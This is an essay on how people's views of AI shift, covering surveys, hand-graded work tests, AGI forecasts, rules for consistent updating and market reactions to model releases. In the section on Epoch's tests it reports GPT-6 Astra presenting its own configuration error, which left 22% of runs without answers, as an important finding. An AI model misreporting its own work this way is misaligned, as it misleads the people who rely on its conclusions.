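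The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares non-users, light users and heavy users in more detail, using a survey of 1,320 Americans in June and July 2026. Non-users had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it up to "a few times", and heavy users had used it "many times" or almost every day.

| Expected effect of AI over the next 10 years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
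|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the United States | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative for the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Positive for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much more hopeful about education but no less worried about jobs or privacy. This is consistent with people learning from AI use only what they can observe while using it. They can see that a chatbot explained a chemistry problem well, but not how many jobs AI will eliminate or what a company will do with their data.

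The table can't show that using AI caused the difference, because people choose whether to use it. Someone who already expects AI to do good has more reason to try it. A person's work or education could also affect both their use of AI and their opinion of it. Only 15% of people under 30 were non-users, compared with 34% of those 65 and over, yet 47% of the younger group expected AI to harm the country and only 30% of the older group did. If using AI makes people more optimistic, some other difference between the age groups outweighs that effect.

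People also move between the groups. Annenberg had surveyed most of the same people in February and March. By the summer, the share of non-users had risen from 16% to 21%, while the share of heavy users had fallen from 38% to 34%. The proportion expecting harm rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users, but hardly changed in the sample as a whole. If some heavy users who disliked AI stopped using it, the gap between the groups would widen even if nobody changed their mind. Chance could also explain part of the shift, because the summer survey included only about 250 non-users.

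A researcher could settle the question by giving people access to AI or taking it away at random. METR has suggested removing access for a month from some of its survey respondents to find out how much they really value it. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep it. The same experiment could show whether a month without AI changes what people expect from it.

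### Impressions that go out of date

An accurate impression of AI can become wrong within months. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete real freelance projects in areas including architecture, video and data analysis. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

Suppose someone gave the best system ten such projects in October 2025 and it failed all of them, which had a 78% chance of happening. At the July success rate, the chance of ten failures would have been 17%. That person would have learned a lot from the trial about the October system but very little about the one that followed.

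Which model a person tries also matters. In the July results, Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Two people who tested AI in the same month could have formed quite different opinions of it. Free versions of chatbots often provide weaker models, so people who have used only those may underestimate what the best systems can do.

People who are disappointed also tend not to try again. The organizational theorists Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. If a tool works half the time, a quarter of the people who try it twice will see only failures. If they give up, they will never find out that it was better than it looked, or that it later improved. People who were lucky at the start will keep using it and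 discover its faults. The errors that last will therefore mostly be underestimates of what AI can do, which could lead people to neglect both its uses and its dangers.

Regular users can fall behind too, if they keep giving AI only tasks it could already do. The faults they learned to look for may also no longer be the important ones. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, November 2026) describes early trials of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It made a website covering 35 works, in which Mollick found no major errors and which he thought would have taken people months to make. But the first version was dull, the next was childish, and the AI noticed neither problem. A user who checked only for invented facts, a habit learned from older chatbots, would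 have missed both problems.

Mollick's trials also show how little even an expert can learn from a few impressive results. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas and produced a plan that Mollick would have admired from a team of MBA students. Mollick ended the trial there, worried that the AI might take customers' money and give them something poor in return. The trial was therefore good evidence that the AI could plan a business, but almost no evidence that it could run one.

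### Hand-graded tests on real work

Epoch AI has made this kind of trial more systematic. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, began in February 2026 by trying to get AI agents to do his job. Epoch AI published the results for three tasks that its staff had done, mostly from Ho's work. The AI failed all three, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

Epoch then expanded the idea into a set of tasks that its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades an AI's work against a list of requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work.

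A casual user could easily have missed the failures. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing, which might have impressed someone who read only its conclusion.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, held in November, in which none of six models met the employee standard. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Someone going by those scores alone might have expected both to do the work acceptably.

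Epoch's comparison is stronger evidence than a personal impression because it uses a fixed standard and reports the AI's failures. But the tasks come from one research organization, and AI did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that called for judgment. The pass mark also hides progress, since a model could meet 95% of the requirements on every task and still pass none of the tasks.

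Epoch's choice of tasks also makes the result look worse for AI. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Someone who remembers only that AI failed every task won't know that Epoch had removed one it could usually do.

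## Do AI forecasts jump after major releases?

Forecasters write down dates and probabilities before anyone knows the answer, so their records show what they believed at the time rather than what they later remember believing. Three records are especially useful for AI: the forecasting website Metaculus, AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly. In all three, people have come to expect more from AI, or to expect it sooner. But it is hard to show that particular releases caused these changes, and the sharpest move toward earlier dates on Metaculus came months before ChatGPT's release.

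### Two questions on Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which scores people for accuracy. Two of its most popular questions are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and they are easy to confuse. The weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), is about a single system that can, among other things, solve the math section of a college entrance exam and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger question also requires expert knowledge, robotic skills and passing a two-hour conversation with a judge who is trying to identify the machine.

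The earlier estimates in this table come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The later ones come from Metaculus and from Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of Metaculus pages.

| When | Weak AGI | Stronger AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
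| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| Late February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| After mid-May 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) reports that the weak date fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, then rose again by about 15 years. It dropped steeply around April 2022, and after that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 affected it much. Both dates fell by more than 16 years between spring 2022 and spring 2023, so someone who compared only those two points would probably credit ChatGPT, which came out between them.

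Most commenters on Metaculus credited the 2022 drop to a Google paper on PaLM, a language model few people outside the field had heard of. If forecasters had been going by whatever came to mind most easily, ChatGPT should have moved them more than anything else. The PaLM paper showed that a model much like GPT-3 kept improving when Google trained it with more computing power. One forecaster argued that the result was predictable but still removed some uncertainty. Another thought the community had been far too slow before the drop and perhaps still was.

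Even the link to PaLM is uncertain. In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a 2023 discussion, readers plotted the forecasts for the stronger question and saw the predicted dates move later throughout 2021, then start moving earlier around December, before PaLM came out. Others thought the data were too noisy to show which month the change began.

The swing after GPT-3 looks more like an overreaction. Alexander thinks forecasters changed their estimate too much, then reversed most of the change "for approximately no reason". But the forecast date later moved to well before 2033. If the later estimates are closer to the truth, the forecasters were right to change their estimate after GPT-3 and should not have reversed it.

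Extrapolating from a run of revisions can also mislead. In the same 2023 discussion, someone fitted a straight line to all the forecasts on the stronger question, whose predicted dates had been moving earlier by about 5.5 years per year. The line implied that the predicted date would match the current date in October 2025. Using only forecasts since the start of 2022 moved that match up to October 31, 2023. Both dates have passed, and later forecasts still put the event years away.

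### How a forecast can jump when nobody changes their mind

Some of the movement on Metaculus may come from new forecasters joining. The weak question had about 20 forecasters at first and 747 by spring 2023, according to The Decoder. During the 2022 drop, the number of forecasters grew from 284 to 354 in about a month. If all 70 newcomers expected AGI very soon, the median would have moved from roughly the 142nd-earliest answer in the original group to the 107th, even if nobody in that group changed their forecast.

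Metaculus also gives more weight to recent forecasts when it combines them, so the median can move even if nobody changes their forecast. If 60 people expect AGI in 2045 and 40 expect it in 2030, the median is 2045. Suppose a new model comes out and the 40 confirm their old answers. If this doubles their weight, they count as 80 people against 60, and the median drops to 2030.

Releases may prompt people to revisit a question without giving them much new information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, wrote that "splashy events cause people to revisit their timelines" and discuss them more. He returned to the AGI question in April and May 2022 after two years without forecasting on it, and he attributed most of the change in his own forecast to thinking the question through again. So a forecast can change after a release because of arguments that were available years before.

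Forecasts can also change because forecasters redefine what they are predicting. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would be able to do everything as well as humans by comparing the computing power needed to train AI with that of the human brain. Her median estimate was 2052. Two years later it was 2040, and Alexander reports that one of her four reasons was a less demanding definition of such AI. A second reason, and about half of a third, was that GPT models were more impressive than she had expected.

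Forecasts can also move later simply because time passes. Someone who gives AGI a constant 5% chance of arriving each year expects it in 20 years on average. If a year goes by without it, they still expect it in 20 years, so their date has moved a year later. They could have predicted this shift, but it isn't irrational, because there was also a 5% chance that AGI would arrive that year, which would have made the date 19 years earlier, and the two possibilities balance (0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19). The weak AGI date's move from January 2026 to October 2027 may therefore reflect the passage of time as well as disappointment.

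### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The last two surveys were fourteen months apart, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between them.

The apparent jump after a major release could reflect a change in who was surveyed. AI Impacts expanded its survey from about 700 participants from two conferences to 2,778 from six, and researchers from the added conferences may always have expected faster progress. Most of the questions stayed the same, though, and the expected dates for human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier, depending on the question. The new participants would have to differ greatly from the earlier ones to explain the whole shift.

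The surveys' medians also depend on how analysts calculate them. Respondents gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must therefore fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgment. These choices matter more for the median date itself than for the change between two surveys analyzed the same way.

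The wording of the question can have a larger effect than any release. In 2016, researchers gave a median date of 2061 for machines doing every task. The median was 2138 when they were asked about a list of particular jobs and then about machines doing every occupation, which means nearly the same thing. If wording can change the median by 77 years, researchers probably don't have firm estimates for an event to change.

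Forecasters may instead pick a number of years that sounds reasonable. Alexander describes Platt's law, a half-serious observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the 2047 median reflects real learning or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. A fixed habit would have kept the distance the same, but in the earlier surveys it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, which suggests that habit isn't the whole explanation.

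### The same people, nine months apart

LEAP avoids the problem of new participants. In the summer of 2025, it asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. In April and May 2026, 264 of them answered again, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers.

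The experts' average rose by 0.20 points, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The average for members of the public, whom LEAP also surveyed, rose by only 0.07. Among the 264, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point. If they were reacting to the same releases, they often disagreed about what the releases meant.

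So nine months of frequent releases produced only a modest shift in this panel. The average could still hide larger reactions, since someone might have changed their forecast sharply after one release and returned to their old view before the second survey. A point on this scale is also a big step, from credit cards to electricity, so a small numerical rise can represent a real change of view. The share of experts who rated a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, as the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

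In the second survey, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100, and the superforecasters' was 2047. At some point in the year of that survey, the Metaculus forecast for its stronger AGI question was November 2030. LEAP's definition is harder to meet because it requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' date was nearly 20 years later than the Metaculus date, although both groups had seen the same models. That gap is about as large as the shift to an earlier date in the weak AGI forecast after GPT-3.

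### Forecasters who moved in both directions

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, introduced a new mathematical model of AI progress and moved its forecast dates later. The following April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier. The update forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

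Their main reason was a trend in METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time a human would need. The team now thought this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. But Kokotajlo also changed how long he assumed those tasks would have to be before AI could take over the engineers' work, from three years to one. The trend did not determine this number, and he cut it because of the "impressiveness" of one new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The change may have been correct, but an impression of a recent release could easily enter a careful forecast in this way.

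In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. The whole team now expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

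A surprise of that size can justify a big change. But METR's figure was an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. When the team kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November, the median date was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, and simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. If a model gives something a probability below 4% and it happens, the model itself may be wrong. The team looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusions.

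Other people revised their forecasts after the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists many skeptics among them, as well as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030. These revisions don't independently confirm each other, because they were largely responses to that one report.

### When a change of mind is inconsistent

Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* offers a way to criticize a jump in a forecast without knowing which forecast is right. Its rule is that people's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The rule allows predictable changes, so someone who is 99% sure who won an election should still expect to become surer on opening the newspaper. This fits the rule because the 99% chance of a one-point rise balances the 1% chance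 of a 99-point fall.

Carlsmith found an inconsistency in one of his own published forecasts. He had given a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. Together these implied that he would put the risk at about 8% if he saw such systems built. Without needing a release to prompt him, he predicted that he would be much more frightened than that, and concluded that the 5% was too low.

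The rule is especially strict for people who give tiny probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. To be consistent, someone with that estimate must think there is at most a 0.01% chance that evidence will ever raise it above 0.2%. If such a skeptic moves to 1% after trying an impressive chatbot, either the chatbot was an extraordinary surprise or the original number was not a serious estimate.

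The rule also limits how often people should expect their probabilities to swing back and forth. One reader of the essay considered a probability that rises from 20% to 30% and then falls back. Someone who follows the rule can give the rise at most a two-thirds chance and the fall at most a seven-eighths chance. The chance they give to ten complete swings must be below half a percent. So someone who expects to alternate between optimism and pessimism about AI with each week's news is already breaking the rule.

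Carlsmith's test needs to know what people expected their future selves to think, which they rarely write down. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed one that uses only the forecasts themselves. For a yes-or-no question, they define:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in p

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Here p is the probability at a given time. Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster:

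expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

People should change their minds because they are learning, and learning should make them more certain on average. Suppose someone will see two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. They start at 25%, where uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Movement is measured as the squared change in probability. If the first toss is tails, they drop to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, they rise to 50% and then go to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. Each happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as their initial uncertainty.

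Now consider a forecaster whose probability of AGI by some date goes from 0.30 to 0.50 after a release, down to 0.35 during a quiet few months, and up to 0.55 after another release:

movement = 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.20² = 0.1025

uncertainty reduction = (0.30 × 0.70) − (0.55 × 0.45) = 0.21 − 0.2475 = −0.0375

The forecaster has changed their mind repeatedly and become less certain. Overreaction would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove overreaction, because the equation holds only on average and a rational person can receive conflicting evidence. By Carlsmith's rule, a rational forecaster could have had up to a 60% chance of the first rise, 77% of the fall and 64% of the second rise, and so up to a 29% chance of the whole sequence.

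One person's forecasts can fail the test on their own only if they move far more. For a rational forecaster who starts at a probability of 0.30, average movement can't exceed 0.21, so the chance of movement above 4.2 is at most 5%. Reaching 4.2 would take 105 changes of 20 percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin prove somewhat lower cutoffs, but they recommend combining many forecasts, with total movement of at least 3, which would take about 30 series like this one.

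They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these people's forecasts moved about 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question also tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports betting market came close to passing the test. The forecasters could have moved too much because they overreacted to new evidence or because they gave too little weight to what they already knew, as the people watching colored beads did.

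Nobody seems to have run this test on a large set of AI forecasts, and it would be difficult. A single release can affect every question about AI at once, so 30 questions would not provide 30 independent tests. The best-known AGI questions also haven't been settled, and their answers are dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that irrationality can't be inferred from a series of expected dates alone, because a ten-year jump that would be remarkable for someone who was sure of the date to within two years is ordinary for someone who was unsure to within fifty.

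For expected dates, the average squared change should equal the average fall in variance, a measure of how spread out the possible dates are. Metaculus publishes ranges, which allow a rough check. On the stronger question, the range was October 2028 to June 2045 in late October 2025 and March 2028 to October 2036 in the later 2026 snapshot. If each range covers the middle half of a bell-shaped forecast, the variance fell by about 110 square years, from about 150 to about 40. The median moved 2.6 years, so its squared change was only about 7 square years. Forecasters became much more certain without moving their median very far, whereas overreaction would produce the opposite pattern. But the real forecasts are lopsided, the test calls for averages instead of medians, and this is one question over less than a year.

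### Were the jumps late corrections?

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people change their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. An AI forecaster with the same habit might overreact to a polished demonstration but underreact to years of steadily improving test scores. If the forecaster then corrected that underreaction on the day of a famous release, the correction could look like a reaction to the release.

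AI Impacts' surveys contain some evidence of such a delay. In each, researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Between 2016 and 2022, while AI improved quickly, the median milestone date moved later by three years. By mid-2023, Alexander judged that AI had reached nine of the milestones, all sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2022 had expected. AI had already reached some of them when the researchers answered. For example, they expected that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, though a program had beaten top players in 2019.

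ChatGPT came out three months after the 2022 survey and reached five milestones that the researchers had put four to ten years away. Their forecasts for those milestones were too late, so the drop to 2047 in the next survey was at least partly a correction, though it may have been too large or too small. Experts don't always predict milestones too late, since the researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted six too early and six too late.

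More recent scores are mixed. Epoch AI graded 421 people's predictions about the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters came from the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of all the forecasters expected machines to be able to do every human task by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
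| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on several tests of AI ability, far too low on revenue and far too high on public concern. They were as likely to underestimate AI as to overestimate it, even though expecting human-level machines so soon might suggest they were prone to hype. Part of the revenue error came from the outdated revenue figure that the survey gave them, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have produced only about $19 billion.

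*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) examined 18 months of predictions and found that most underestimated the pace of AI progress. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, had predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd had often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Giving more weight to recent events would have improved those forecasts.

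In spring 2026, LEAP's participants predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached the low end of that range, at three hours and six minutes on METR's test.

Memorable news can distort how people grade forecasts as well as the forecasts themselves. Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in Epoch AI's exercise, predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how, amid a flurry of news about AI proving theorems, she decided that this prediction had clearly failed, then checked and found the case more ambiguous. Her January prediction about the length of software tasks, by contrast, looked too conservative by early March.

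Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet. A forecaster who underestimated test scores may still have been right about the economy, so a surprising score doesn't justify an equally large change to every forecast about AI.

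### A mathematical surprise

Mathematics is the clearest example of experts expecting a breakthrough too late. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in LEAP's first survey, in mid-2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. AI Impacts had asked more than 1,000 researchers a similar question in December 2024, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

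On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its AI systems that the equations describing fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) included a version that a computer can check, and Quanta Magazine covered the result the same day in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that the proof was found with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

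LEAP's experts had given such a result a 60% chance of happening by 2040, so they were wrong mainly about the timing. Assuming a constant yearly rate, that forecast implies only about a 6% chance of it happening by September 2026. An event that unlikely should have changed their views about AI and mathematics considerably, whether or not it made the news.

The Riemann hypothesis is the more famous problem, so people may remember its proof best. But that proof came ten weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Forecasters who updated correctly on those results should already have thought another famous proof more likely. If a forecaster's predicted dates hardly moved before November and then jumped, the forecaster was probably reacting to the problem's fame or correcting a mistake that was already evident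 from the earlier proofs.

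## Share and bond prices around AI releases

Traders have a strong reason to weigh AI news carefully. If they overreact to a new AI model, they lose money to someone who judged the news better, whereas a forecaster on Metaculus loses a few points. *AGI and the EMH*, an essay on what interest rates imply about AI, adds that anyone who thinks the market has misjudged AI can profit by betting against it.

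Such bets correct prices only imperfectly. A trader who buys during a panic can be right about a company and still run out of money if the panic gets worse. Prices also mostly reflect the beliefs of people with a lot to invest, so they are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

### How an event study works

Prices move every day, so a fall after an AI release proves little by itself. An event study compares the price change in a short window around an announcement with the change that would normally have occurred:

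abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Researchers usually estimate the expected return from how the share has moved with the market. Suppose a share typically moves 1.5% for every 1% change in the market. If the market falls 1% on the day of a release and the share falls 6%, the expected return is −1.5% and the abnormal return is −4.5%. They add up the abnormal returns over the window and check whether the total is unusual for that share.

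The method measures only surprises, because a price should already include whatever traders expected. If everyone expects an excellent model and gets one, the price should hardly move. The results also depend on the length of the window. A two-day window can miss information that leaked early or that traders took a week to understand, while a two-month window includes a lot of unrelated news.

### Government bonds

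*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI companies. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until the government repays it, and the yield falls when the bond's price rises. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so either belief should make bonds less attractive and push yields up.

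Bond yields fell around major AI releases. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and yields were still lower six weeks after the release. For a 20-year bond that pays everything at maturity, a fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price by about 2%.

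Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates to see whether chance could explain this. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, and allowing for the number of bonds tested, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%.

They also divided the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast date for the stronger AGI question moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13). The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. It typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the model. If so, investors began reacting to the model before the public launch that people remember.

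It is unclear which belief changed. In a simple economic model, each release lowered either investors' expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the changes would add up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points, respectively. It is hard to believe that three years of increasingly capable AI made investors so much gloomier about growth, or made an extreme outcome seem so much less likely to them.

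Other explanations are consistent with investors becoming more hopeful about growth. AI might enrich shareholders, while people who buy safe bonds save more because they expect to lose income. Wealthy shareholders might also save most of their gains, partly in bonds. Or faster growth might make the US government better able to repay its debts. In that case, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price.

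*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) complicated the result by adding open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across 47 models, yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so a belief that AI is advancing can't alone explain both movements. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and those that didn't, which conflicts with the later result from Andrews and Farboodi.

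If yields do fall reliably around closed releases, this looks more like underreaction than overreaction, because the falls lasted at least six weeks and an overreaction should have reversed by then. As with AI forecasts, though, a run of real surprises would produce the same pattern.

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear effect of AI releases on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or on the shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. Someone who remembers how far Nvidia's shares fell after one Chinese release could easily overestimate how much AI releases usually move them.

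### DeepSeek and Nvidia

That release came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek's claim to have trained a leading model very cheaply, which later alarmed investors, first appeared with an earlier model called V3. DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 on December 26, and the programmer Simon Willison discussed the technical paper the same day in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* (2024). DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares this with an estimated $79 million for GPT-4.

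On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released R1, which it said performed on par with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. American markets were closed that Monday and did not crash over the next four trading days.

DeepSeek's app had been available since January 10, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025), but it became famous over the weekend of January 25–26. Economy Middle East reports that it rose from 31st place to first in Apple's US store within a couple of days, reaching the top on Sunday. A 12,000-word blog post by Jeffrey Emanuel, which argued for betting against Nvidia and discussed DeepSeek among other threats, also went viral that weekend. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, 35 people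 had read the post a day after he published it, before investors with millions of followers shared it.

On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, a record for a single day.

The cost claim had been public for a month and R1 for a week before the crash. This delay suggests that attention played a large part. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) points out that specialists noticed R1 immediately, but public attention peaked on the day of the crash.

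Some information was new, though. Taboga notes that prices moved after outside analyses and the first usage figures for the app had circulated. The cost figures came mostly from DeepSeek itself, so a week of outside scrutiny could have made its claims more believable. The app's ranking was weaker evidence, since an app's popularity doesn't show that it was cheap to build.

The pattern of gains and losses also suggests that traders were thinking about what the news meant. Taboga compares it with the reaction to Kimi K3, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released on July 16, 2026:

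| Change in price | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

If AI could run on fewer chips, Nvidia would suffer, but companies that buy chips or use AI might gain. Shares in Meta and Amazon rose slightly in January 2025. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that American firms with more exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to less exposed ones around DeepSeek's release.

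Kimi K3 was nearly as capable as the best American models, but Moonshot did not present it as a breakthrough in cost. After its release, the largest losses in Taboga's comparison were at Zhipu AI and MiniMax, Chinese companies that sell competing models. If traders had only been reminded of DeepSeek, they should have sold Nvidia hardest again. Other news makes the comparison uncertain. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga therefore doesn't treat the figures as effects of the releases.

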